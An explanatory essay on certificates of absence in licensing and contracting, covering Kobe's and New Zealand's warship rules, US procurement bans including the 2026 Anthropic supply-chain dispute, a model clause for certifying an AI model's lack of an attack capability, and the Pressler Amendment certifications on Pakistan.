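# Certifying that something is absent as a condition of a licence or contract

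## What it means to certify that something is absent

A negative certification is a signed statement that a named thing, use or capability is absent, which another party requires before granting a licence, a contract, aid or entry to a port. A 1985 law made US aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Public buyers ask contractors to state that they use no equipment from a banned supplier. Exporters ask customers to state that a machine tool will not end up in a missile factory. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, offered lighter duties to AI developers who certified that a model lacked certain dangerous capabilities.

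An authority that asks for a certificate of absence wants to keep something out but cannot easily check whether it is there. The applicant or contractor usually can, or could find out more easily. Requiring a certificate is a way to get that party to check and sign a statement of what it finds.

### Four roles

The certifier is the person or body that signs the statement and is accountable for it. The relying party is the authority or buyer that grants the licence or contract based on the certificate. The verifier is whoever tests or inspects to check whether the certificate is true. The beneficiary is whoever gets the sale, aid, berth or other benefit that depends on the certificate.

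The four roles of certifier, beneficiary, verifier and relying party are rarely held by four separate parties. Very often the certifier is also the beneficiary, as when a supplier signs for its own product. The supplier gains from a false statement, but there is a reason to let it sign, because it knows the product best and stands to lose money and future business if the statement turns out to be false. There may be no verifier, in which case the relying party files the paper and nobody tests anything. In other cases the supplier also runs the tests it reports on, and so holds three of the four roles. The relying party can also certify the absence itself without asking the beneficiary anything, which is roughly how New Zealand handles visiting warships.

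### Three kinds of claim

"Absent" covers claims that differ a good deal in what could ever prove them.

Some certificates state that a thing or a capability is absent, for example that a ship carries no nuclear weapon or that an AI model cannot carry out a certain attack. The claim describes the object's present state, so in principle someone can check it by examining the object. The absence of a thing is easier to establish than the absence of a capability. An inspector can rule out a weapon by opening every compartment large enough to hold one. A capability has no location to search, so testers can only try to elicit it. If they fail, the model may lack the capability, or the testers may not have found the way to elicit it.

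Other certificates state that a product is not used, for instance that a contractor has no cameras from a banned maker in any of its offices. The evidence comes from purchase ledgers, equipment inventories, network scans and statements from subcontractors. In a large firm, the certifier mostly passes on what other people have told it. The claim can also quickly become false, for example if a branch office buys one of the banned cameras.

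An end-use statement is a buyer's or exporter's signed statement that goods will not go to a forbidden user or use. There is nothing to inspect at signing, because the use lies in the future. The relying party can check who owns the buyer, what it did with earlier shipments, and whether the order makes sense for its business, but only a later visit can show where the goods went. This is the hardest of the three claims to punish as a falsehood, because a buyer who breaks the promise may not have been lying when they signed it.

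### One find against any number of clean searches

All three claims are easier to disprove than to prove. A single genuine find refutes "there is none", but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove it. Such a search supports the claim only to the extent that it would have found the thing if it were there.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability, before any search, that the thing is present, and let d be the probability that the search finds it if it is. Suppose also that the search never raises a false alarm. After a clean search the probability that the thing is present falls to

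p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose that p, the probability that the thing is present, is 20% before the search, and that d is the chance that the search would detect it if it were there. If d is 90%, a clean result lowers the probability that the thing is present to about 2.4%. If d is 50%, the probability falls to 11%, and if d is 10%, it falls only to 18%, which hardly justifies the search. If d is zero, a clean result changes nothing. This last case is common in practice, since a certifier who writes "we know of none" without having looked has reported a search with d equal to zero. The value of a clean result therefore depends on what the search would have found if the thing had been present. Repeating the search helps only if the second attempt can catch what the first one missed, so ten searches with the same blind spot are worth little more than one.

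A reported find can also be wrong, because a detector can misfire or a witness can be mistaken, but someone can usually examine the find further. When a search finds nothing, only the search itself can be examined.

### Kobe asks the ship

The city-run Japanese port of Kobe has a rule meant to address this problem. American warships entered the port 432 times between 1960 and 1974, according to Japan Press Weekly's *US applies for its warship to be permitted to call at Kobe* (2025), from a news service close to the Japanese Communist Party. The best account of the rule's origin and recent trouble is Kobe City's *経済港湾委員会記録* (2025), the minutes of a city assembly committee meeting on 24 March 2025. A councillor named Awahara, who defends the rule, recalled there that the United States had long given assurances that it brought no nuclear weapons to Japan. Then in 1974 an American admiral, Gene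 LaRocque, testified to Congress that its ships did carry them.

Miyazaki Tatsuo, the mayor at the time, promised to keep nuclear-armed ships out, and his port staff had to work out how. Nobody on the quay can see what is in a warship's magazine, and the national government's assurances had just lost credibility, so the staff decided to require a signed statement from the visitor. Since the assembly resolved on 18 March 1975 to refuse ships carrying nuclear weapons, the port has asked every foreign warship for a document certifying that it carries none. Even a Chilean navy sailing ship supplied one. By Awahara's count, 22 ships had come in under the rule, and only a Canadian supply ship, in 1998, had entered without the document. Japan's Foreign Ministry vouched for that ship. The city let it into the harbour but never gave it a berth, and it tied up at a Japanese naval base instead.

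In Kobe's design, the sending navy is both certifier and beneficiary, and the city is the relying party. There is no verifier, and city officials do not board the ship.

The United States will not say whether any particular ship carries nuclear weapons, even when the ship obviously carries none. If the navy denied that its minesweepers carried them, people could take its silence about a destroyer as a sign that the destroyer did. Kobe required visiting warships to certify that they carried no nuclear weapons, so no American warship came there for fifty years.

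USS Warrior was the one that finally did. *USS Warrior Visits Kobe* (U.S. Naval Forces Japan, 2025) describes it as a minesweeper about 68 metres long with a crew of around 90. The ship submitted no certificate. On the day it arrived, Hasegawa, the head of the port bureau, gave the committee two reasons why the city had let it in.

One ground was a letter from the Foreign Ministry. The city wrote to the ministry on 7 March, and on 13 March it replied that the ship had no capability to carry nuclear weapons and that the Japanese government therefore had no doubt that it carried none. The ministry relied on American announcements that the US had withdrawn tactical nuclear weapons from ships in 1991, removed the equipment for carrying them from surface ships in 1994, and retired the nuclear Tomahawk missile in 2010. The other ground was a conversation on 14 March, in which the US consul general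 told Hasegawa that, as general policy, the navy puts no nuclear weapons on its surface ships, and added that he could not comment on individual vessels. On 21 March Hasegawa telephoned to ask about the Warrior itself. The consul general answered only that the situation was as US policy described, and the city issued the permit that day.

The Warrior was almost certainly free of nuclear weapons, since it was a small minesweeper armed mainly with machine guns. The councillors who objected did so because nobody in a position to know had confirmed this for that particular ship. The committee's chair, Okawara Suzuko, asked why the consul general had not simply written it down if everyone was so sure. Hasegawa replied that this was hard for a port manager to discuss and was a matter between the two governments. He maintained that he had asked consulate staff for the certificate before the meeting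 of 14 March, but he had no record of the date. Okawara, who had the record of the meeting, pointed out that it contained no mention of a certificate.

Hasegawa also told the committee that the city would keep asking for certificates. When pressed on whether it would turn away a warship that did not supply one, he said he meant to follow that procedure but the mayor would make the final decision. He later said the city would discuss its method case by case. Judging by those answers, the certificate has moved from being a condition towards being a request.

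When the Warrior was due to call at Hakodate, in northern Japan, in September 2026, the city's mayor put the question to the American consulate in Sapporo. Hakodate City's *米国海軍艦船「ウォーリア」の函館港入港について* (2026) reproduces the consulate's reply, which referred him to the Japanese Foreign Ministry. But the ministry bases its answer on what the United States has published. Osaka City, which made the same inquiry about another American ship, received the same list of announcements, with the conclusion limited to the present time. A mayor who follows the referral therefore gets the ministry's restatement of American policy statements he could have read at the start.

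### New Zealand asks its own prime minister

The *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* leaves the decision to the prime minister. Under section 9, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship to internal waters, which include the ports, only if "satisfied" that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device on entry. The definition of such a device includes a weapon that is partly assembled or in pieces, but excludes a missile or other carrier that can be separated from it. Section 11 bars nuclear-powered ships outright.

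New Zealand's practice since the Act began has been not to seek a declaration from the sending state, according to submissions to the prime minister that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2022) released after a request under the country's information law. Instead, ministry staff gather what information they can and recommend an answer. The ministry's current guidance, *Diplomatic Clearances For Aircraft and Vessels* (2026), describes the same procedure. The prime minister is therefore both certifier and relying party, the officials come nearest to being a verifier, and the visiting navy is a beneficiary that signs nothing about weapons.

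Two of the released submissions, both from 2016, show what the judgement rests on. In the submission on the Indian patrol vessel INS Sumitra, officials noted that India had one nuclear-capable missile for launch from surface ships, the Dhanush. India had launched it from two specially adapted vessels of another class, using a conspicuous platform on the flight deck. The officials concluded that a ship of the Sumitra's class would not carry it. This is decent evidence by the test above, because the equipment would be hard to miss if it were aboard.

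For the American destroyer USS Sampson the reasoning was broader. The US ambassador had repeated that May that his government would neither confirm nor deny anything, so officials based their argument on the whole fleet instead of the individual ship. The United States had finished removing tactical weapons from surface ships by 1992, had withdrawn its last nuclear cruise missiles from attack submarines by 2013, and had no tactical nuclear weapons left except bombs that naval aircraft no longer carried. If no such weapon exists for a destroyer, there is no need to search the destroyer. The officials added that they held no secret information to the contrary. This amounts to a clean search whose d is unknown, since it depends on whether Wellington would have learned of a hidden weapon. The conclusion rests mainly on the fleet-wide argument, which depends on American announcements that outside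 experts accept as reliable.

Any such finding is a little weaker because it is made in advance. The submission on the Sampson was made in late August, with a decision due by mid-September, for a visit in November. The Act refers to what a ship "will not be carrying", so the prime minister is making a forecast as well as stating a fact. For aircraft, the forecast can cover a longer period because the Act allows approvals for a whole category. In November 2024 the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2025) recommended one covering certain foreign military aircraft for all of 2025.

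### What each rule reveals, and whom it keeps out

Under Kobe's rule, when the port enforces it, the one party that knows whether a weapon is aboard makes a statement about that particular ship. Under New Zealand's, that party provides nothing new. Officials instead write an argument, which the public may read years later with parts blacked out. The Act also requires the prime minister, who makes the decision, to weigh strategic and security interests, and the paper on the Sampson called the visit a "natural and welcome addition" to a naval celebration. The prime minister cannot waive the condition on weapons for a friendly country, but the government that judges whether the weapon is absent may also want the ship to come.

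The two rules exclude different ships. Kobe's excludes ships from navies that refuse to say whether they carry nuclear weapons, whatever the ships actually carry. It kept out American destroyers long after 1992, when on the New Zealand analysis they had nothing to declare. New Zealand's excludes ships about which officials cannot reach a conclusion. In 1985, before the Act, its government turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan as potentially capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and the United States suspended its alliance obligations, as *Aotearoa-New Zealand's Nuclear Prohibition Law* recounts. In 2016 a destroyer from the same navy could enter, even though the navy still would not disclose what it carried, because the weapons had since been removed from the fleet. Kobe could not take that change into account as long as it insisted on a signature. When the city gave way in 2025, it reasoned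 from the class of ship and the published policy, much as New Zealand does, but without a law that made anyone answerable for the conclusion.

### What a certificate adds to a ban

New Zealand's Act also contains plain bans, such as the one on stationing or storing a nuclear explosive device in the country, which carries a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Such a ban can be enforced only after someone finds the device. With a certificate, a named person must state before entry that no device is present, so if one is found later, it is clear who was responsible for knowing.

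Certification also makes a false statement a wrong in itself. A buyer who finds a banned component in a delivered system may struggle to prove that it did any damage. With a certificate, the buyer has to prove only that the supplier's statement was false and that the supplier had whatever degree of knowledge the law requires. The threat of liability influences suppliers, who have money to lose and want further contracts, but it has little effect on navies. The Act preserves the legal immunities of foreign warships, and its criminal penalties do not extend to the section on their entry. Kobe had no more leverage. According to a councillor's recollection in Kobe City's minutes, Miyazaki thought that if a ship came in without a certificate, the matter would be one of good faith and the city would have to protest.

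A certificate also turns away those who will not sign, and this is how the requirement worked in Kobe for fifty years. It sorts applicants by whether they will make the statement, which is only loosely related to whether the thing is there. A navy prepared to lie could have entered Kobe at any time with a weapon aboard and a signed certificate. How much the relying party can learn from a refusal depends on why the applicant refuses. The American navy refuses for all its ships, so its refusal gives no information about any one of them. A supplier with no such policy who declines to certify its own product when the contract depends on it has probably either found the thing in question or not looked for it.

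## Writing the claim so that it can be true or false

A certificate is useful only if somebody can decide later, from evidence, whether it was true when the certifier signed it. A supplier's certificate that its software is "free of security risk" does not meet this condition, because two honest engineers could examine the same program and disagree. The drafter has to specify what must be absent, where and when, how hard the certifier must have looked, and what the certifier must do if the thing is found later.

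US procurement law has a familiar example of all five decisions. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 bans equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies, and from three smaller Chinese makers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, applies the ban through a statement that bidders make and a clause that binds the winner.

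### The object

The drafter can name the banned thing or describe it. If the ban names a company or a product line, a clerk can check the claim against invoices, and there is little to argue about. But the ban then misses a new firm, or a banned camera sold under another label. A description such as "equipment from firms under foreign control" covers new firms, but every certifier has to decide which firms fit it, and two certifiers may decide differently.

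Congress combined the two methods in Section 889. It named the five companies, added their subsidiaries and affiliates, and let the defence secretary add firms that he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government. For Huawei and ZTE, the ban covers telecommunications equipment generally. For Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, which make radios and cameras, it covers equipment for security purposes such as guarding government buildings, so whether a camera is banned can depend on its purpose as well as its maker.

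Components need their own rule because few firms buy them separately. Section 889 applies to a system if covered equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of it, which the regulation defines as a component necessary for the system to work properly. Equipment that can neither redirect users' data nor make it visible is exempt.

### The boundary

Section 889 contains two prohibitions, which contractors call Part A and Part B. Part A, in force since August 2019, stops agencies from buying the covered equipment or systems that contain it. Part B, in force since August 2020, stops them from contracting with a company that uses such equipment, even in an office that does no government work. A caterer with a Huawei router at its head office could supply an army canteen under Part A alone, but Part B means it needs to replace the router first, unless an exception or waiver applies.

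Limiting the claim to the contract is cheaper, and the people doing the work can usually vouch for the tools they use. But if they share a network or an accounting system with the rest of the firm, people can argue over whether the claim covers it. A claim that covers the whole firm settles that argument and also takes business away from the banned maker, if that is one of the aims. But the person signing then has to vouch for branch offices they have never visited, and a firm that sells little to the government may stop bidding.

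Subcontractors raise the same problem. The drafter can make the main contractor answer for all of them, which gives the relying party one firm to pursue. Alternatively, each subcontractor can sign for itself, so that the claim comes from someone who can answer the question. Under Section 889, Part A passes down to subcontractors, while Part B applies only to the company that signs with the government. When the regulators issued the Part B rule in 2020, they said they were considering extending it to a bidder's domestic parents, subsidiaries and affiliates.

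### The date or period

A claim about a single day is the easiest to check but the soonest out of date. A claim about a whole period protects the relying party for longer, but part of it is a promise, and breaking that promise is as hard to punish as breaking an end-use statement. The two parts of the Section 889 statement differ in this way. In Part A the bidder states whether it "will" or "will not" supply covered equipment under the contract, and in Part B whether it "does" or "does not" use any. The contract clause then keeps both prohibitions in force until the work ends.

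Separating the statement that something is absent from the promise to keep it absent is usually helpful, because an inventory from the week of signing can show that the statement was false, while only a later event can break the promise.

### The knowledge standard

A certifier that states without qualification that something is absent bears the risk of its own honest mistakes. That is reasonable where it has complete control, as a manufacturer does over its own recipe. Where it relies on hundreds of suppliers, careful firms will refuse to sign or will charge for the risk, while careless ones will sign anyway. At the other extreme, a statement made "to the best of our knowledge" is easy to sign and gives a firm a reason not to look.

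"After reasonable inquiry" lies between them, and its value depends on how it is defined. In the Section 889 rules it means an inquiry "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about who made or provided the covered equipment it uses. The inquiry need not include an internal or third-party audit, so a company has to search its own files but does not have to open a camera to see whose parts are inside. The chance of finding a banned device, d in the earlier arithmetic, therefore depends on how good those files are and is lower for a company that keeps few records.

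The drafter can do better by listing the steps the certifier must take: search the purchase ledger for the past five years, scan the network for devices from the named makers, ask each supplier in writing, and keep the replies. An outsider can then check whether the certifier did the work, even if nobody can check directly whether the devices are absent.

### The duty to report a later discovery

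Without a duty to report later discoveries, a firm that finds the banned item a month after signing can keep quiet and still have told the truth. Under the Section 889 clause, a contractor that finds covered equipment during the contract, or hears of it from a subcontractor or anyone else, must report it within one business day. Within ten more business days, it must say what it is doing about the equipment. The second deadline is useful because one day is enough to raise an alarm but seldom enough to find out how the equipment got there. It also matters that the clause covers reports from any source, because otherwise a firm could argue that its network engineer knew about the equipment but the person who signed did not.

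### The fight over Anthropic

In 2026 US defence contractors began receiving demands to certify the absence of a product made by Anthropic, an American AI developer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits on use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he did so under two statutes in early March.

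| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
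| Contracts affected | defence purchases for national security systems | potentially all federal contracts; for Anthropic, the department's only |
| Position in November 2026 | designation set aside, permanent injunction | designation in force, rehearing petition pending |

Anthropic challenged the first designation in California. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. He argued that the two limits gave Anthropic a veto over military operations, and that the department would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party that might alter or disable it during a war. In court the government moved away from the claim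 that Anthropic might interfere during operations and argued that it might poison a future version. The government pointed to the company's hostile statements to the press and an executive's question about the use of Claude in one operation, and asked the judge to defer to the department's expertise in such predictions.

Anthropic answered that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use. It had stated its two limits openly, as contract terms, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin accepted this. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, and did not consider a supplier that bargains stubbornly in the open to be an adversary. The department had also failed to explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough, and had never obtained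 the risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence that its own rules required. She also held that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, without first giving it a chance to respond. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

Supporters of the department thought she had given too little weight to its practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful military uses.

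That argument was more successful under the second statute. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one (summarised in National Law Review, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the company's motive is irrelevant. The majority accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and that a chance to respond afterwards was enough given the need to act quickly. It found that the ban was caused by a contract dispute and not by Anthropic's public advocacy, since the department had worked with the company during years of that advocacy.

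Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it ends a list about sabotage and malice. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives the example of a cloud provider that says it will cut off service if the government does not pay its bills.

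Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the wording differs. Their findings on why the government acted are much harder to reconcile, because both considered largely the same events. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it challenges the broad reading of the statute, the skipped notice procedure, the due process ruling and the treatment of its evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive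 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### The certificates contractors received

None of this litigation settled what a contractor was supposed to sign. The object of the ban, "Anthropic products", is very clear. Its boundary was much less clear, because officials had described it in several ways within a week. Hegseth's announcement barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute. The designation under Section 3252 covered national security systems. A memo of 5 March from the department's chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove the products from all their systems, and extended the prohibition to all contracts with defence firms. The standard FASCSA clause bars use "as part of the performance of the contract".

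The requests that followed varied just as much. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a July note from a law firm that advises contractors, describes different offices of the same agency sending requests with different wording and deadlines. Some offices asked for a simple confirmation about current use, and others for a detailed statement of compliance or removal by a set date. Most requests concerned the department's systems or contracts, but some went beyond the recipient's contract, and a few contractors had no supply-chain clause in their contract.

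Main contractors then wrote their own versions for their subcontractors. Some used questionnaires to ask them whether they planned to adopt Anthropic's technology and whether any supplier further down the chain used it. On one type of form, the subcontractor could either certify a "verified absence" after a comprehensive audit of its systems and its own suppliers, or admit use and attach a plan for complete removal by a fixed date. The FASCSA clauses generally require only a reasonable inquiry, with a report within three business days if the contractor finds covered use. So a subcontractor that made a reasonable inquiry and found nothing could meet its duty under the clause, but without a comprehensive audit it could not honestly choose either option. Many of the questionnaires ended by citing the federal law against false statements.

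Some of the simplest forms were also defective. Mayer Brown saw check-box wording that arguably let a contractor tick either box. Here is an invented example: "The contractor [does] [does not] use Anthropic products under this contract, or has removed them." A firm that removed Claude last month can tick either box, because "or has removed them" makes both statements true. If the relying party later accuses the firm of lying, the firm can point to a reading on which it told the truth. A drafter can avoid this by asking about only one fact per box and asking about past use separately.

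Better boxes would still leave "performance of the contract" unclear. The National Law Review asks whether it covers a personnel or accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports the contract only indirectly, or a company-wide software package that includes Claude. It expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely because they cannot tell what is covered. Vague wording can therefore lead firms to adopt the wider ban that the government had no power to order.

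Mayer Brown advised contractors to name the contract, the clause and the product in their reply, to describe what they had reviewed, and to certify no more than they had checked. This adds the precision that the form lacks. It is also worth asking for the legal basis of the request. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that contractors have no duty to remove the products or certify anything until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. A request based only on Section 3252 relies on a designation that a court has set aside.

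### When the key word is itself in dispute

A contractor can find out whether it pays for Claude. But some certificates depend on a word that the two sides understand differently, and then no amount of searching can establish whether the certificate is true.

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's shared purchasing, came close to this in a draft clause on AI systems that it put out for comment in March 2026. The draft would have required contractors to use only American AI systems, with no foreign components. A modern model may contain open-source code from contributors in dozens of countries and run on chips made in Taiwan, so the clause would need to define "foreign component" with a list or a test, such as who controls the company that supplied it. The draft also required AI systems to be neutral and free of ideological bias, an idea taken from a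 2025 presidential order. A buyer could test a narrower claim, such as that a model gives equivalent answers to a fixed set of paired questions that differ only in the political party named. There is no such test for "neutral", and a supplier and an agency with opposite politics could sincerely disagree about whether a system is neutral. The agency published a second draft in June. Neither draft binds a supplier unless its terms appear in that supplier's contract.

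Executive Order 14173, which President Trump signed in January 2025, goes further by making the certifier give a legal opinion. Federal contractors and grant recipients must certify that they operate no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion that violate federal anti-discrimination law. They must also agree that compliance with that law is material to the government's decision to pay, which would help support a claim under the False Claims Act, the US law on defrauding the government.

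Every recipient already had to obey the law, but the administration and many recipients disagree about what it forbids. In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance with examples ranging from scholarships restricted by race, which are legally risky on almost any view, to asking applicants about "lived experience", which many universities and employers think is lawful. A university that asks about lived experience could sign the certification in good faith and still be accused of fraud.

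Courts have also split over this. In February 2025 a federal judge in Maryland blocked enforcement of the certification, partly because recipients could not tell which programmes it covered. In April a judge in Chicago stopped the Labor Department from requiring it of Chicago Women in Trades, a non-profit that trains women for skilled manual work. The Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Maryland, suspended the Maryland order in March 2025 and overturned it in February 2026. It reasoned that the text requires only compliance with existing law, and that a recipient who thinks officials have misread the law can contest that when they try to enforce it. This answers the constitutional challenge, but the person signing still learns what the certificate meant only after an accusation. A drafter who wanted a checkable claim would name the practice, for example "no scholarship that we fund restricts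 applicants by race".

### The invented example: the ministry's clause

In the invented example, a ministry is buying an AI model for $100 million, of which $20 million is the supplier's profit. It will sign only if the supplier certifies that the model cannot carry out a certain network attack unaided. Suppose the ministry's first draft is this:

> The supplier certifies that, to the best of its knowledge, its AI is secure and cannot be used for hacking.

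Nobody could show this to be true, and it would be hard to prove it a lie. Almost any capable model can help a person with some step of an intrusion, so a strict reader would call the statement false the day it was signed. The supplier would reply that "hacking" obviously meant something more serious. An invented second draft fixes the terms:

> This statement covers the model identified in Annex A by version number and digital fingerprint, with the software tools listed there and including components made by others. It does not cover the supplier's other models. "The attack" means starting from one ordinary user account on the test network in Annex B and gaining administrator control of its main server within 24 hours, with no human help after the first instruction. On the date of signature, the model completes the attack in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts under the test plan in Annex C, not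 counting attempts in which the model refuses. The supplier has carried out the test plan, has put the question in Annex D to every team that trained or tested the model, and knows of no result that contradicts this claim. Until the contract ends, the supplier will tell the ministry within three business days if it learns from any source that the model has completed the attack, and will sign a new statement before the ministry installs a new version.

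The first paragraph replaces "its AI", which could mean any model the supplier has ever made, with a definition. The digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files, changes if anyone alters them, so the parties can prove later which model the supplier tested. The definition includes the tools because a model that can run programs can do things it cannot do by writing text alone. It also includes components made by others so that the supplier cannot blame a part it bought.

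Paragraph 2 specifies when "hacking" starts and finishes, and sets a time limit for it. It also settles what "unaided" means, which the parties would otherwise argue about as soon as an engineer typed a hint halfway through.

Paragraph 3 replaces "cannot" with a rate because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. The ministry has to choose that rate based on how often it could tolerate a successful attempt, and the test plan has to include enough attempts to distinguish a rate below 1 in 100 from one somewhat above it. The sentence on refusals is there because a model that declines to attack may still be able to, and a user may find a way to persuade it.

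The fourth paragraph replaces "to the best of its knowledge" with two tasks that leave records, running the tests and questioning the supplier's teams. If the supplier skipped the tests or failed to question one of its teams, the ministry can prove the paragraph false without having to show what the model can do. Questioning the teams also stops the supplier from passing the official tests while ignoring an engineer who saw the attack succeed the month before.

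Paragraph 5 covers what the supplier learns after signing "from any source", including a report from an outside researcher. Each version needs a new statement because the old one does not cover a model with a different fingerprint.

The second draft promises less than the first appeared to. A model that needs 30 hours to take over the server satisfies it, and so does one that excels at another kind of attack. The ministry should therefore write Annex B with the people who defend its real network, so that the supplier certifies against the attack they fear. The supplier will want the annex finished before it names a price, because it cannot estimate its risk on a $20 million profit until it knows what would make its certification false.

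## Why certifiers sign false certificates

A clearly worded certificate can still be false, and the person who signs it often wants the deal to go ahead. Between 1985 and 1989 two American presidents certified five times that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. In those years their own officials reported that Pakistan was producing bomb-grade uranium and lying about it. Many of those officials' papers are now public, so anyone can compare them with the certificates.

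### The Pressler Amendment

In the 1980s, the United States wanted Pakistan not to build a nuclear bomb and needed it as a base and supply route for the Afghan guerrillas fighting Soviet troops. President Carter had suspended aid in 1979 under the 1976 Symington amendment because of Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. President Reagan then worked with Congress to get Pakistan a waiver because of its role in Afghanistan, as the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) recounts.

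In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted to make further aid to Pakistan depend on a certificate that the country neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. A president probably could not have signed that honestly, because an American assessment of 1983 had found "unambiguous evidence" of an active weapons programme, as quoted in *Pakistan and the F-16's* (Pressler 1995), a Senate speech with written exhibits. The White House and its supporters in Congress won a weaker text, which Senator Larry Pressler backed, according to *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, the historian William Burr's survey of declassified papers for the Wilson Center.

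The Pressler Amendment allowed aid to Pakistan in a given fiscal year only if the president certified in writing that year "that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would "reduce significantly" the risk of its possessing one. The amendment originally covered American aid generally, but Congress later narrowed it, and the version in the U.S. Code (22 USC 2375) applies only to military aid and sales. The section does not define "possess", specify how sure the president must be, or set a penalty for a wrong certification.

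Reagan certified on 25 November 1985, 27 October 1986, 17 December 1987 and 18 November 1988, and George Bush on 5 October 1989. The October 1986 certificate, Reagan's *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1986), consists of "I hereby certify" followed by the two conditions, without evidence or qualification. The later memoranda by Reagan (1987, 1988) and Bush (1989) repeat the sentence word for word.

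A great deal of aid money depended on that sentence. A $3.2 billion aid programme ended in September 1987, and the administration wanted $4 billion for the next six years. Only Israel, Egypt, Greece and Turkey received more than Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*. The November 1988 certificate opened the way to $621 million for fiscal year 1990, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Bush Should Tell Pakistan's Bhutto*.

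In October 1990 Bush could no longer sign the certificate, and the United States withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them, and American military credits had financed the other 11. In April 1991 Bush asked Congress to drop the certificate, insisting that he would pursue the same policy without it. The aircraft were still undelivered in 1995, when Pressler proposed sending them to the Philippines and Taiwan instead.

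### What officials knew when the presidents signed

In November 1982 Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, was breaking his assurances. The following month Reagan gave Zia a list of "red lines". Aid would end if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, passed on the technology, violated international safeguards or reprocessed fuel outside them. In 1984 Reagan added enriching uranium above 5% (a bomb normally needs around 90%), and Zia promised to stay below that level.

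Twelve days after the first certificate, a Defense Intelligence Agency cable passed on a source's claim that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon in early October" with Chinese help. The agency had received similar reports and was still trying to confirm this one. The claim was weak evidence of a bomb, but it directly contradicted what the president had just certified.

The most important paper on how officials understood the certificate is *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance*, a memo to the national security adviser dated 16 June 1986 from Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Adelman reported that Zia had broken his 5% enrichment pledge, lied when confronted, and continued to produce highly enriched uranium. He wrote that Pakistan now had enough for one or more devices, and that obtaining it had been the last major obstacle.

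Adelman then reminded the White House that the administration's definition of possession included "either a fully assembled device or all the elements" that would let Pakistan assemble one quickly. Pakistan's continuing weapons work also undermined the claim that aid was reducing the risk. For both reasons, he did not see what basis his agency would have for "a convincing statutory certification".

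The State Department's briefing book for a visit by Pakistan's prime minister that July called certification "very problematic" unless Pakistan did something to help convince Congress. The department estimated that Kahuta, running at capacity, could make enough material for several devices a year, but it assessed that Pakistan did not possess a device, and Reagan certified in October. *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a newspaper report from the following week, described intelligence of dramatic recent progress towards a weapon. An official told the paper that nobody should take the certificate as approval of the programme.

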